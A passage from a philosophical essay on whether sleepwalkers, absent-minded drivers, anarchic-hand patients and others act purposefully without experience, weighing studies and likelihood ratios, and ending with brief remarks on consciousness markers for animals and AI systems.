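Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a sleepwalker experienced something. If he experienced nothing, he will remember nothing. If people normally forgot half of such experiences, his amnesia would lower that chance to 33%. But if his hippocampus was asleep, as it was in one of the recordings from inside the brain, he might forget 95% of them, and his amnesia would lower the chance only to 49%. The 95% is made up, but the drinkers and the surgical patients show that people can forget this much.

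This calculation never raises the probability above the starting point. To conclude that the sleepwalker had an experience, we would need other evidence, and the evidence that persuades us about drinkers is mostly missing in his case. A drinker can describe a toy two minutes after seeing it, while the boy who walked to the toilet at night didn't respond to his name.

Blackouts and sleepwalking also start from different states. A man who has a blackout at eleven was talking and laughing at ten, and as far as anyone can tell, the main thing that changed was his memory, so we would need a special reason to think his experience stopped. A sleepwalker gets up from deep sleep, when he may or may not have been experiencing anything, so we can't assume that ordinary experience continued from before.

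## The absent-minded driver and the anarchic hand

Sober, healthy people also forget long stretches of what they have done. An experienced driver may arrive home with no memory of the last ten miles, although she stopped at the lights and kept to her lane. She was awake and experiencing something, but it is less clear whether she experienced the road. If she didn't, people can steer a car using visual information they don't experience, even without a seizure or a sleeping pill.

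### Armstrong's long-distance driver

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong made this kind of driver famous. In *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, Stoljar traces the example to a 1968 book in which Armstrong described somebody driving a very long way in monotonous conditions. The driver suddenly "comes to" and realises that he has gone many miles "without consciousness of the driving, or perhaps of anything else". Yet he has kept the car on the road, and may have changed gear or braked.

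Armstrong thought the driver must have perceived the road to stay on it. In later work he distinguished perceptual consciousness, which is being conscious of things around you, from introspective consciousness, which is being aware of your own state of mind. He concluded that the driver lacked introspective consciousness. Because something important seems to return when the driver comes to, Armstrong took introspective consciousness to be consciousness in the central sense.

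He also thought this awareness serves to keep track of our own thinking. Walking to the pub only requires a person to keep track of the streets, but to do a sum in his head he has to keep track of how far he has got, which means being aware of his own mental state. On this view, the driver could manage without introspection as long as he only had to drive. Stoljar points out that introspection might be necessary for reasoning without having a function of its own. A heart can't pump blood without being located somewhere, but being located somewhere isn't one of its functions.

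Stoljar also doubts that the driver example shows that introspection is central. Before he came to, the driver wasn't paying attention to the road or the gears either. His attention to the road and his awareness of himself returned at the same moment, so we can't tell from the example which of them made the difference. A driver who spends the journey planning a dinner party is an even worse example for Armstrong, because she may be well aware of her own thoughts throughout but not paying attention to the road.

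### Whether drivers experience the road and forget it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had long been fond of the absent-minded driver as an example of intelligent action with unconscious perception, but he came to doubt it. He thought that if somebody had asked the driver at various moments what she had just seen, she could surely have given at least a few sketchy details. In that case, she experienced the road but kept forgetting it as she went.

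The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe proposed something similar in 1999 for people who fail to report an object in plain view, which psychologists usually call inattentional blindness. In the best-known example, about half of the people counting basketball passes don't report a woman in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Wolfe suggested that such people may see the object and then forget it because they weren't attending to it. He called this inattentional amnesia.

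Osborn and Blackmore (2006), in *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, questioned people as they drove in a video game. Seventeen players drove around Edinburgh for 20 minutes while listening to a recorded story. A light on the screen or a buzzer in the headphones interrupted them 16 times, and they then said what they had just been aware of. Of their 255 answers, 144 (56%) were about driving. The other answers don't show that the players were unaware of the road, because someone who mentioned the story may have been experiencing both. But a racing game probably demands more attention than an empty motorway, so the players may have been aware of their driving more often than Armstrong's driver would be.

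The experiment also tested a more radical idea from Dennett, that there is no fact about which of two things a person was conscious of until something, such as a question, settles it. If so, Osborn and Blackmore reasoned, the light on the road should have produced more answers about driving than the buzzer. There was almost no difference, with 74 of the 128 answers about driving after the light and 70 of the 127 after the buzzer.

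Practice changes what drivers notice. In *Driving on familiar roads* (Charlton and Starkey, 2013), people drove the same simulated route many times. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Navigating Familiar Roads May Lead to Driving on "Autopilot"*, by the fifth and sixth sessions they began to say they were "zoning out". By the seventh, they were less likely to notice that a building had disappeared or a traffic sign had changed, but better at noticing changes that affected their steering, such as missing lane lines. Evidently they had become less attentive only to the parts of the road they didn't need. But people who have to report changes are likely to watch for them, so these drivers may have been more alert than they would be on the way home.

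Drivers can also fail to recall something they looked at moments earlier. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) studied this at simulated junctions in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*. The University of Nottingham reports that drivers looked at an approaching vehicle but couldn't recall it seconds later on up to 15% of occasions, and that they were about five times more likely to forget a motorcycle than a car. The researchers assume that the drivers saw the vehicle when they call the error "saw but forgot". Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, discuss mistakes in which people "look but fail to see". The two errors could look the same to an observer, because the direction of a driver's eyes doesn't show whether the driver saw the vehicle and forgot it or never saw it.

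People can even forget things they had to attend to. Serious Science describes an experiment in which people saw one letter among three digits and had to say where the letter was, which they seldom got wrong. After several rounds, the experimenters unexpectedly asked which letter they had just seen, and people did little better than chance. They must have taken in something about the letter to tell it from the digits. Shen, Wyble and Chen think that after attention selects information, a second selection can keep it out of memory. This makes Dennett's account of the driver more believable, because a driver has to see each bend but has no reason to remember it.

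Other laboratory evidence suggests that people with inattentional blindness fail to see an unexpected object, rather than seeing and then forgetting it. This is hard to test because people questioned afterwards may have forgotten the object, while people warned beforehand will look for it. Ward and Scholl (2014), in *Inattentional blindness reflects limitations on perception, not memory*, avoided both problems by giving people the wrong expectation. Their participants counted how often white shapes crossed a line. After a coloured cross or letter had drifted across the screen, the experimenters told them to press a key immediately if they saw anything else unexpected. The same object appeared twice more, and then a different one crossed the screen in the opposite direction.

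Of 100 people who had missed the first object, 13 missed the new one, which was in view for about five seconds. When the familiar object appeared again instead, only four out of 100 missed it. Forgetting is a poor explanation for the 13 misses, because people could press the key at any time while the object was in front of them. They might have experienced the object without being able to use that experience to press the key, but that would be a failure of access, not memory.

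Two indirect tests suggest that people often fail to report unattended things because they didn't perceive them, rather than because they forgot them. *Inattentional Blindness Versus Inattentional Amnesia for Fixated But Ignored Words*, a brain-imaging study from 1999, found that when people were fully occupied with something else, their brains no longer responded differently to words and random letters, even if they were looking straight at them. That would be surprising if they had read the words and then forgotten them. In *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, Rensink (2025) used arrows and other shapes as cues. He argues that a cue people had briefly experienced and then forgotten should still have had its normal effect on them. Because the unreported cues had different effects, he concludes that most failures to report them were failures of perception.

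Still, people who say they noticed nothing may have noticed something. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports experiments on about 25,000 people online, most of whom had only one chance to notice an unexpected object. In one experiment, participants compared the arms of a cross while a red line appeared to one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. Participants then had to say which side the line had been on, and 63.6% of those who had said no were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This could happen if about a quarter of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, or if all of them had a slight hunch. A hunch could come from unconscious perception, as in blindsight, so the result doesn't prove that anybody experienced the line, but it does make a simple "no" weaker evidence that somebody experienced nothing.

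Most of these experiments used objects that were irrelevant to the task. People can count passes without noticing the gorilla, but a driver has to respond to the lane and the car in front. So it is quite possible that an absent-minded driver never experiences the new building on the corner, but does experience the bends and forgets them almost at once.

### Zombie agents and the two visual pathways

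Even if the driver experiences the bends, that experience may not cause the steering. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that the brain contains many "zombie agents", specialised systems that quickly and unconsciously carry out routine jobs such as moving the eyes, keeping one's balance or shaping the hand to fit a cup. In their account, a slower, conscious system deals with situations that the routines can't handle.

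Research on the brain's two main visual pathways gives this some support. One pathway runs from the visual cortex down into the temporal lobe and helps people recognise what they see. The other runs up into the parietal lobe and helps guide movement. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged the first pathway in a patient known as D.F. She couldn't say which way a slot was tilted, but she turned a card to the correct angle when posting it through the slot.

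D.F. apparently used the angle of the slot without experiencing it, but she knew that there was a slot in front of her and that she was supposed to post the card. The philosopher Andy Clark and others therefore reply much as Bayne did about seizures. They argue that experienced perception selects the target and the fast system only works out the movements.

On this account, an absent-minded driver might consciously pick a gap in the traffic and leave the details of steering to the fast system. The reply is less convincing for a long, uneventful stretch of road, where a driver who chose her destination an hour ago may not have to select anything new for the next few miles.

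But such a system would work badly if her plans changed. Brandeis University's *The pilot and autopilot within our mind-brain connection* gives the example of somebody who has always turned right to park at work. If new rules require a left turn, he will probably turn right anyway out of habit. An awake driver can notice the mistake and correct it, which is largely why people blame her for careless driving but excuse a sleepwalker. Penfield's driver, who went through red lights during his seizures, apparently couldn't correct himself in this way.

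### A hand that acts against its owner's wishes

The absent-minded driver does more or less what she wants, but in anarchic hand syndrome, also called alien hand syndrome, a person's hand does things the person is trying to prevent. Bayne (2024) describes several cases in *Against Unconscious Volition*. The syndrome is associated with damage to the inner part of the frontal lobes and to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain.

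An anarchic hand may suddenly grasp a doorknob, take hold of the steering wheel while the patient is driving, or lift a cup of tea to the patient's lips when the patient knows the tea is too hot to drink. One patient complained that the hand "has a mind of its own". Patients try to restrain the anarchic hand with their other hand.

These patients are awake and can object to the hand's movements as they happen, so their reports don't depend on remembering an episode afterwards. A patient can also see the cup coming towards her and may well be frightened of being scalded. She seems to lack only the experience of lifting the cup herself. According to Bayne, patients know about these movements roughly as they know about another person's, by observing them.

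The anarchic hand is better evidence of purposeful movement without an experience of acting than anything the absent-minded driver does. But the patient sees the cup and knows where it is, so her case isn't evidence that a person with no experience at all could lift one. It is also difficult to rule out an experience that she can't report. If damage has partly cut off one half of the brain from the other, the half controlling the hand might support experiences that the half controlling speech has no access to.

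### Bayne's argument that volition must be conscious

Bayne uses the anarchic hand to argue that unconscious volition is impossible. A volition, in his sense, is roughly a mental event that starts an action and guides it as it happens. It differs from an intention, which a person can have for weeks without thinking about it.

1. Volition belongs to the whole person, not just to some part of the person's brain.
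2. Whatever belongs to the whole person must be able to contribute to central coordination, in which a person's beliefs, plans and desires work together to guide what they do.
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordination.
4. So unconscious volitions are impossible.

"Conscious" here refers to experience, not access. Bayne admits that people rarely notice experiencing a volition, because someone picking up a glass usually attends to the glass.

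The anarchic hand looks like a counterexample, since something in the patient's brain starts and guides the movement without her experiencing it as her own. Bayne replies that the movement isn't volitional, because the sight of a cup triggers it and her beliefs and plans can't stop it. He contrasts her with a dieter reaching for a doughnut, who will stop if you tell him it's poisoned. Bayne thinks the patient would have to restrain her hand, perhaps by sitting on it. This is plausible, but he doesn't cite an experiment that tested it.

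Bayne thinks the first premise is self-evident and the second is secure. Most of the disagreement is likely to be about the third, so he defends it, starting with perception. Unconscious perceptions can speed up or slow down people's thinking, but people don't seem able to weigh them against their plans and beliefs. He borrows Block's suggestion that experience seems to "grease the wheels" of access, and extends it to volition.

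The evidence about perception supports a weaker claim than Bayne needs. Even if people never reason with information they don't experience, that wouldn't show that such reasoning is impossible in general, and experience might still be a by-product of access, as Block suggested. Conclusions about perception also may well not apply to volition. A driver's decision to brake might draw on everything she knows about the road and be fully under her control without her experiencing the decision itself.

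Bayne's example of Pete, a distracted father, doesn't close this gap. Pete normally takes his son to kindergarten, but it is closed, so he has to look after him at work. Preoccupied, he parks and leaves the boy asleep in the car, and the boy dies of heat exhaustion. Pete is aware of parking and walking to his office, but the knowledge that his son is in the back never comes to mind. Bayne says that if it had, Pete would surely have acted on it. That seems right, but Pete's knowledge was neither active nor conscious, so the example doesn't show whether knowledge that became active without becoming conscious could have saved the boy.

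Pacing around a room while lost in thought is a harder case for Bayne, because many people would say they weren't aware of it. He points out that you would stop if you noticed a venomous snake in the corner, and concludes that the pacing belongs to you as a whole person. He also suggests that you are aware of it in the background. But the snake example shows only that something you consciously see can interrupt your pacing. A fright can also interrupt your breathing, even if you weren't experiencing each breath.

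Bayne likewise thinks Armstrong's driver may have been only faintly aware of driving and formed little long-term memory of it. That is possible, but it makes the third premise difficult to test, because whenever someone denies having been aware of an action, Bayne can say that the awareness was faint or that the person forgot it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out purposeful behaviour without experience, because Bayne allows that an anarchic hand can pursue a goal without volition. To apply his argument to a sleepwalker, we would first have to find out whether her plans and beliefs could affect what she was doing.

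### Mele, Rosenthal and Carruthers on unconscious volition

The philosophers Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal both think that volitions can be unconscious. They appeal to experiments by Benjamin Libet, who asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note when they first became aware of the urge or decision to do it. The readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported becoming aware of their decision only about 200 milliseconds before it. Rosenthal takes the readiness potential to be, or to accompany, a volition that is unconscious for about a third of a second and then becomes conscious.

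Bayne gives two other explanations of the readiness potential. It might reflect an urge, which people don't always act on. Researchers find it by averaging recordings made before many movements, so, as Mele points out, they don't know how often it occurs without a movement following. Or the potential might be largely a product of this averaging. The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and his colleagues argue that if brain activity drifts up and down at random and people move when it crosses a threshold, the average will show a steady rise even without any planning. Either explanation would considerably weaken Libet's results as evidence for unconscious volition.

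Rosenthal also has a theoretical reason. Like Armstrong, he holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. A volition could then occur without this awareness, just as a driver could see the road without being aware of seeing it. Bayne replies that being conscious of a pain may be more like smiling a smile than like looking at a pig. On that view, a pain can be conscious without a second mental state directed at it. Bayne's reply shows that Rosenthal's theory isn't true by definition, but the theory could still be right.

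Peter Carruthers goes further and doubts that people have any conscious will. If you say to yourself "I'll get up now", he thinks the thought doesn't directly make you get up, because further unconscious processes have to turn it into an action. If he is right, experience could still influence what people do, but they would never experience the event that finally determines their action. Then either Bayne's third premise would be false or nothing would count as a volition in Bayne's sense.

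### Awake sleepwalkers who walked while counting backwards

Kannape and colleagues compared how well 11 diagnosed sleepwalkers and 11 people matched for age and sex monitored their own walking while awake. Participants watched a life-sized virtual body copy their movements on a screen, and had to walk it into a target about 1.8 metres away. On some trials, the computer turned the virtual body's path by 5, 10, 15 or 30 degrees, so participants had to veer the other way to reach the target. After each trial, they said whether the movement on the screen matched their own.

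Participants did 88 trials while only walking and another 88 while counting backwards from 200 in sevens. The awareness threshold in the table is the angle at which they rejected the false movement half the time, so a lower threshold means they rejected smaller deviations.

| Group and task | Walking speed | Awareness threshold | True movement wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepwalkers, walking only | 0.73 m/s | 13.2° | 7% |
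| Sleepwalkers, walking and counting | 0.72 m/s | 10.5° | 16% |
| Controls, walking only | 0.68 m/s | 13.4° | 6% |
| Controls, walking and counting | 0.59 m/s | 16.5° | 6% |

Counting slowed the controls but not the sleepwalkers. Kannape and colleagues conclude that walking is more automatic in sleepwalkers, so it competes less with mental arithmetic. But they don't report how well people did the sums, so the sleepwalkers may have kept up their speed partly by putting less effort into counting.

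When distracted by counting, sleepwalkers rejected more of the false movements than controls did, including 97% of the 30-degree deviations compared with 84%. We would expect the opposite if they were particularly bad at monitoring their actions. However, they also became more likely to reject movements that were truly their own, so they may partly have become readier to say "no". If we subtract the percentage of true movements each group rejected, the gap shrinks to 3 percentage points, with sleepwalkers at 81 and controls at 78.

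Kannape and colleagues compare this state with sleepwalking "in the absence of full consciousness", but their participants were wide awake, looking at a screen and answering questions. The results may reveal something about how sleepwalkers control their walking, though not what they experience while sleepwalking. The researchers also advise caution because the groups were small.

The smallest deviation is more useful for understanding how people act without monitoring themselves. When the computer turned the path by 5 degrees and people were only walking, both groups accepted the movement as their own on well over 80% of trials, yet they corrected their course by an average of 3 to 4 degrees. Kannape, Schwabe and Tadi (2010), in *The limits of agency in walking humans*, had also found that healthy people monitor the position of their bodies imprecisely while walking.

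So people who are awake and watching what they are doing can adjust their steps without realising it. The unmonitored reading proposes something similar for sleepwalkers. But these participants knew they were walking and missed only a slight change of direction. A sleepwalker who experienced the room but did not know she had left her bed would be missing far more.

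## What the cases share, where they differ, and what purposeful behaviour is worth as evidence

The healthy walkers who corrected their steps without noticing could at least say what they saw on the screen. In most cases cited as action without experience, nobody questioned the person until the episode was over. The table compares these cases with others where somebody asked during the episode. In the last column, "lost memory" means the person probably had experiences and forgot them, and "undecided" means the evidence doesn't clearly favour one explanation.

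| Case | Complexity of the act | Response to new facts | Speech | Immediate report | Later memory | Brain evidence | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepwalkers at home | Moderate: finding a toilet, leaving a room | From none to good | Recited or fitting | Nobody asked | Usually none | None | Undecided |
| Kenneth Parks | High: a long drive, then an attack | Unknown on the road | Confessed afterwards | Nobody asked | Nothing of the first drive, fragments of the rest | None from that night | Undecided for the drive; some experience during the attack |
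| Arousals in the laboratory | Low: looking around, sitting up, handling bedclothes | Hardly tested | Common | An experience after about half or more | Not tested | Back of the cortex more active before reported experience | Lost memory for some, no experience for others |
| Sleep talkers | Low: speech only | Seldom tested | Largely grammatical | An experience after about half | Usually none | Resembles preparation to speak | Lost memory for many |
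| Lucid dreamers | Moderate: answering sums | Good | Signals with the eyes or face | Signalled that they were dreaming | Partial | REM sleep | Experience, with some details forgotten |
| Sleepers sorting words | Low: smiling or frowning | Good within one task | None | Nobody asked | Often none | Faster, more complex activity before a response | Lost memory, tentatively |
| Dr Z | High: an examination and diagnosis | Good, if his account is right | Advised the patient | Nobody asked | None | Temporal-lobe damage found after death | Lost memory, tentatively |
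| The cyclist | Moderate: turning around and riding home | Steered by sight | None described | Nobody asked | None | None | Undecided |
| Ricky | Low: one word | Understood a command but didn't obey | "Yes" | None | Remembered the command | None described | Experience without full control of action |
| Penfield's patients | High: piano, busy streets, driving | Mixed | None described | Nobody asked | None | None described | Undecided |
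| Drinkers in a blackout | High: conversation, sometimes driving | Often good | Often normal | Most remembered toys and films after two minutes | None after half an hour | Alcohol disrupts the hippocampus | Lost memory |
| Patients under sedation or anaesthesia | Low: turning over, squeezing a hand | Some follow commands | Possible under light sedation | Some signalled pain | Little or none | Slow waves at the front don't prevent responses | Lost memory for those who spoke or signalled pain |
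| People who had taken zolpidem | High: cooking, driving, shopping | Mixed | Some conversation | Nobody asked | Usually none | None | Undecided |
| Absent-minded drivers | High: miles of driving | Good when something unexpected happens | Normal | Often about driving | Patchy | None | Lost memory for the bends; other things perhaps never seen |
| Patients with an anarchic hand | Moderate: lifting a cup, taking the wheel | Poor | Normal | Feel that the hand acts by itself | Normal | Damage to the frontal lobes and corpus callosum | Experience of the movement, but not of making it |

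### The most elaborate acts have the weakest evidence

We know least about many of the people who did the most complicated things. Nobody questioned Parks, Dr Z or Penfield's patients while they were acting, and we have no recordings of their brain activity at the time. Prompt questioning and good recordings come mostly from people who sat up in bed, smiled at a word or squeezed a hand. To argue that elaborate behaviour happens without experience, you therefore have to combine elaborate behaviour in one group of people with evidence of missing experience in another.

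Some of the laboratory arousals give the no-experience reading its best support. Within seconds, people denied having experienced anything, and the back of the cortex had been less active beforehand. But most of these people did very little, and that reading isn't the best explanation for any of the elaborate acts in the table. People who could be questioned during an episode or within a couple of minutes afterwards, such as the drinkers and the lucid dreamers, often showed signs of experience. We can't assume that Parks would also have given a sensible answer, because people who can answer questions are probably more awake than people who can't.

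Nearly all of these people forgot at least part of what happened, including those who almost certainly experienced it, so amnesia doesn't help much in deciding which of the others experienced something. We also can't use a person's control over their actions as a substitute for memory, because either can fail without the other. The drinkers could answer questions but later forgot them, and Ricky remembered a command he hadn't been able to obey.

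Bayne considers whether a patient having a seizure that starts in the temporal lobe might have several fragments of experience at once, such as a feeling of fear and a snatch of music, that don't form a single overall experience. One sign would be that the fear could affect what she did but not enter her memory, while the music could enter her memory but not affect what she did. He doesn't claim that anyone has shown this happens, but if it does, a patient who honestly describes everything she remembers could still leave out an experience that guided her behaviour.

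Apparent complexity can also be misleading. Someone watching an experienced driver sees hundreds of small corrections to the steering. Bayne argues that experts group such movements into larger units, so the driver may only have to think of turning into the next street. A task's unfamiliarity may therefore be a better guide to experience than how long or complicated it looks. Rider's removal of the knife, Dr Z's diagnosis and the dreamers' sums all required people to deal with something new, but there is good evidence of experience only for the sums. The sums fit Searle's claim that experience makes behaviour flexible, but one well-documented example isn't enough to establish it.

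### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who cite sleepwalkers as a reason not to infer experience from behaviour often argue that some purposeful behaviour occurs without experience. They then assert, without arguing for it, the separate claim that purposeful behaviour is poor evidence of experience.

A light in the window of a house at night is good evidence that somebody is home if most occupied houses are lit and most empty ones are dark. This is true even though some people leave a lamp on a timer when they go away. To show that the light is poor evidence, you would have to show that empty houses are lit almost as often as occupied ones, and finding one lamp on a timer wouldn't be enough.

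Bayne makes the same point about agency. To be a marker of consciousness, he says, voluntary action only has to raise the probability that the person is conscious. It can do that even if people sometimes act the same way with no experience.

Some made-up figures show how little a few exceptions might matter. Suppose a man has experiences for 18 hours of every 24, counting his dreams, and acts purposefully for 12 of those hours. He has no experience for the other six hours, but sleepwalks for ten minutes of them every night. He therefore acts purposefully for 67% of the time when he has experience and about 3% of the time when he doesn't. At a random moment, he would be 24 times more likely to be acting purposefully if he was having an experience than if he wasn't. His purposeful behaviour would therefore be strong evidence of experience, even though he acted without it every night.

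The strength of the evidence depends on what else you know about the moment you observed the behaviour. If a neighbour tells you that the lamp in a particular house comes on every evening whether or not anyone is there, its light is almost no evidence that someone is home, though a light in another house on the street still is some evidence. Once we know that the man has just got up from deep sleep and doesn't answer to his name, we can no longer use the figure of 24. We would need to know how often sleepwalkers in that state act purposefully when they are having experiences and when they are not. At two in the morning his behaviour might be only weak evidence of experience, even if the same behaviour would be very good evidence at two in the afternoon.

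The claim that purposeful behaviour occurs without experience can mean several things. People certainly do things without noticing. There is good evidence that they can also use visual information they don't experience, as D.F. apparently did when she turned a card to fit a slot, but she was awake and having many other experiences. The best candidates for purposeful action with no experience at all are the complex arousals after which Valomon and colleagues' participants reported nothing. Those reports could be wrong, and the acts were small, such as moving an arm under a blanket or reaching for a phone. Some behaviour of this kind quite likely happens without experience, but nobody has shown that anything like a long drive does.

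### How much a complex arousal tells us

The same study lets us estimate a likelihood ratio from real people. Participants reported an experience after 61% of complex confusional arousals and 33% of simple ones, excluding seven arousals with no usable report. The study's list of individual episodes gives the following numbers for the remaining arousals.

| | Reported an experience | Reported none |
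|---|---|---|
| Complex arousal | 14 | 9 |
| Simple arousal | 7 | 14 |

To get the likelihood ratio, we have to read down the columns, not across the rows.

1. Of the 21 arousals with a reported experience, 14 were complex, which is 67%.
2. Of the 23 arousals without one, nine were complex, which is 39%.
3. Dividing 67% by 39% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.
4. If we start with even odds that the person is having an experience, seeing a complex arousal changes the odds to 1.7 to 1, or 63%.

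If we instead apply the published percentages to all 26 complex and 28 simple arousals the paper mentions, we get a ratio of about 1.8 and a probability of 64%, which is almost the same.

This is a modest change. Seeing only a simple arousal would lower the probability from 50% to about 35%. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who thinks sleepwalkers have only a 10% chance of experiencing anything should raise that to about 16% after seeing a complex arousal, and someone who starts at 90% should go to about 94%. These two people could agree completely about how strong the behaviour is as evidence and still disagree about whether the sleeper is having an experience.

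The ratio is very uncertain. Even if we treat every episode as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1, so the data are compatible with complexity having no value as evidence. But the episodes weren't independent. Two participants account for eight of the 14 complex arousals with a reported experience, and without them the ratio falls to about 1.2.

The missing reports could raise or lower the ratio. It would be about 2.1 if the people in the three complex arousals without a report had experienced something and those in the four simple ones had not, and about 1.2 if the reverse were true.

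We also have to rely on what people said to decide which arousals involved experience. After one of the complex arousals, a man first said he had experienced nothing, and after another, a different man first said he remembered nothing. Both then reported an experience. If the interviewers had treated their first answers as denials, the ratio would have been about 1.4.

Some of the people who reported nothing after simple arousals may also have forgotten an experience. Slow waves tended to be stronger in the simpler episodes, though not significantly so. If people in simple arousals were more deeply asleep, they may have been worse at remembering. People could then report experiences more often after complex arousals even if they didn't have them more often.

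"Complex" does not mean quite the same as "purposeful" either. Valomon and colleagues called arousals complex if they involved purposeful or larger body movements, so the category included both throwing a pillow while shouting at an imaginary intruder and stretching out an arm while whispering. A study that separated large movements from purposeful ones might find that purpose matters more than these figures suggest, or that it hardly matters.

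Most importantly, everyone in this comparison was already partly awake. It compares people who did something purposeful with people who opened their eyes and looked around, not with people who lay still, so we can't use it to judge how strong purposeful behaviour is in general as evidence of experience.

Lying still is also weak evidence that someone has no experience. Valomon and colleagues point out that people falling asleep lose the will to act while they are still conscious, and suggest that the opposite might happen in a parasomnia, with a strong drive to act and little consciousness. Dreamers who never move are a more familiar example of people who have experiences without showing them.

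Speech and frightened expressions can convince observers, but they may be weaker evidence of experience than complex behaviour is. In Cataldi and colleagues' study, people spoke in 43 of the 75 episodes (57%), and in nine of the 11 after which they denied any experience. They looked frightened in 17 of the 75 and in four of those 11. So neither sign made experience look more likely in that study. Eleven episodes are too few to conclude that either makes it less likely, especially since the experimenters could interview people only when they recognised an episode as it happened, and noisy episodes are easier to recognise.

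Speech can still be good evidence of experience when a person is answering a question they have never heard before. A correct answer to a new sum, whether spoken or given by a substitute for speech, should have a higher likelihood ratio than an unprompted mumble.

### Patients who may be conscious but cannot say so

Doctors already rely on purposeful behaviour to distinguish the minimally conscious state from the vegetative state in people with severe brain injuries. If purposeful behaviour were worthless as evidence of experience, we could learn from a diagnosis of the minimally conscious state what a patient can do, but nothing about whether she experiences anything.

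The cases in the table don't support such a pessimistic view. The behaviour that is hardest to interpret is mostly practised, such as driving a familiar route or playing a piece on the piano. A patient who raises a finger because a doctor asked her to is doing something nobody could have predicted from her habits. The drinkers and the lucid dreamers could also respond to new requests, and the evidence that they were having experiences is among the best in the table.

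Following a command is fallible evidence, though. Many of the anaesthetised patients who squeezed a hand on command did not clearly distinguish the command from nonsense. A brain-injured patient might also move by chance just after the doctor speaks, or react only to the sound of a voice. Doctors can reduce the risk of being misled by repeating the request, asking for different movements and checking how often the patient moves unprompted.

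A patient's failure to respond is much weaker evidence, because she may be unable to hear, understand or move. Bayne mentions an example from William James in which somebody tries to raise his arm and believes that he has done so, not knowing that something is holding it down. His attempt is real even though the arm doesn't move. A patient with a damaged brain could likewise be trying to follow a command without anyone at the bedside being able to tell.

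Brain recordings can sometimes detect such attempts, as they apparently did with the 23-year-old woman who imagined tasks on request. Researchers still inferred consciousness from her doing what she was asked, but they looked for the response in her brain activity instead of her movements.

According to Bayne, the study suggested that she could sustain the imagery, which takes more than a momentary reaction to a word. This weakens the objection that the words of the instruction set off this activity automatically, much as hearing "tennis" might briefly bring a racket to mind. But it does not prove that she experienced what she was imagining.

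As with the epilepsy classification, the diagnosis itself is not further evidence. If a doctor calls a patient minimally conscious because she squeezed his hand, the diagnosis is a conclusion drawn from the squeeze.

We also can't apply the sleep laboratory's ratio of 1.7 to patients in a hospital ward. Bayne thinks a person's overall state, such as being drowsy, delirious or minimally conscious, affects both which experiences they can have and what they can do with them. The same movement could therefore be good evidence of experience in one state and poor evidence in another. He notes that seizures, delirium, light anaesthesia and the minimally conscious state seem to have a lot in common, and wants researchers to map these similarities. That would help doctors judge when a finding from one group applies to another.

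Even with a good map, we would still need people to tell us what they experienced. Some patients recover enough to be asked, but they may have forgotten, so a missing memory would be no better evidence that they experienced nothing than it is for a drinker. Doctors don't need to be sure before acting, though. A one in five chance that a patient feels pain may be reason enough to give her a painkiller if it would do her little harm.

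### Creatures that may never have had an experience

Outside humans, there are no confirmed reports of experience to check behaviour against. Researchers studying animals therefore look for several markers and estimate a probability. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, suggest adapting this method to AI systems, because wrongly attributing morally important experiences to them and wrongly denying them could both do serious harm. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, warn that people tend to see minds wherever they see purposeful behaviour. In their model, such behaviour counts for less than evidence about how a system is organised in detail. Their estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, but these illustrate how much the result depends on the assumptions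 and do not measure the actual probability.

Human automatisms may not count against crediting an unfamiliar creature with experience. Even if a sleepwalker can open a door while experiencing nothing, the sleepwalker has experiences at other times, so the case doesn't show that a creature that never experiences anything could do the same. Bayne suggests that, for all we know, "it is only conscious agents that are able to act unconsciously". An animal that opens a door might therefore have to be capable of experience, even if it experiences nothing while doing so.

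This could be true because people need experience to learn a routine but can then sometimes run it without any. Parks learned to drive while awake, and Dr Z had listened to many chests before the examination he later forgot. It could also be true because an automatic routine only works inside a system that normally uses experience to choose goals and correct mistakes, as an autopilot works only in an aircraft that somebody has built and set on course.

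If Bayne's suggestion is right, an animal that opens a door might be doing so automatically, but it would still have experiences at least some of the time. Automatisms would then make us less confident about what a creature is experiencing now, but not about whether it can have experiences at all.

One way to test the version about learning would be to look for a purposeful skill that somebody acquired entirely without experience. Suppose a sleepwalker got better over several weeks at opening a lock she had never seen or touched while awake. This would be such a skill if there were also good evidence that she experienced nothing during those nights. None of the people in the table is known to have learned a new skill this way, but nobody seems to have looked for it in them, and it would be very hard to show that a sleepwalker had experienced nothing.

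Bayne's suggestion faces a good objection. The boy's walk to the toilet depended on how his brain was working that night. If the circuits for seeing, balancing and walking were enough to get him there without experience, a creature born with only those circuits should be able to do the same. It might inherit through evolution what the boy learned through practice. His earlier experiences would explain how he acquired the routine, but not why a creature without any experiences couldn't have one.

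Much simpler things also behave as though they had goals. A white blood cell can pursue a bacterium, change direction when the bacterium does and engulf it. This is purposeful behaviour in a broad sense, but few people think the cell experiences the chase or ever could. So if "acting" only means behaving purposefully in this sense, things that are incapable of experience can probably act too.

Bayne could reply that he is talking about intentional action, which involves a creature's plans and beliefs, and that a white blood cell has neither. That is reasonable, but it may also exclude many automatisms. He and Levy argue that a person's plans and values can't stop the routines that run during an automatism, and he denies that an anarchic hand's movements are volitional for a similar reason. If a sleepwalker isn't acting intentionally, her behaviour doesn't show that intentional action can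 occur without experience, or help to show that only creatures capable of experience can act intentionally while unconscious.

The dispute therefore depends partly on whether automatisms are closer to the white blood cell's chase or to what the same people do when they are awake. Some probably resemble one and some the other. A startled look at the start of an arousal can be explained without plans or beliefs. Dr Z's diagnosis, if it happened as he described, is much harder to explain without them.

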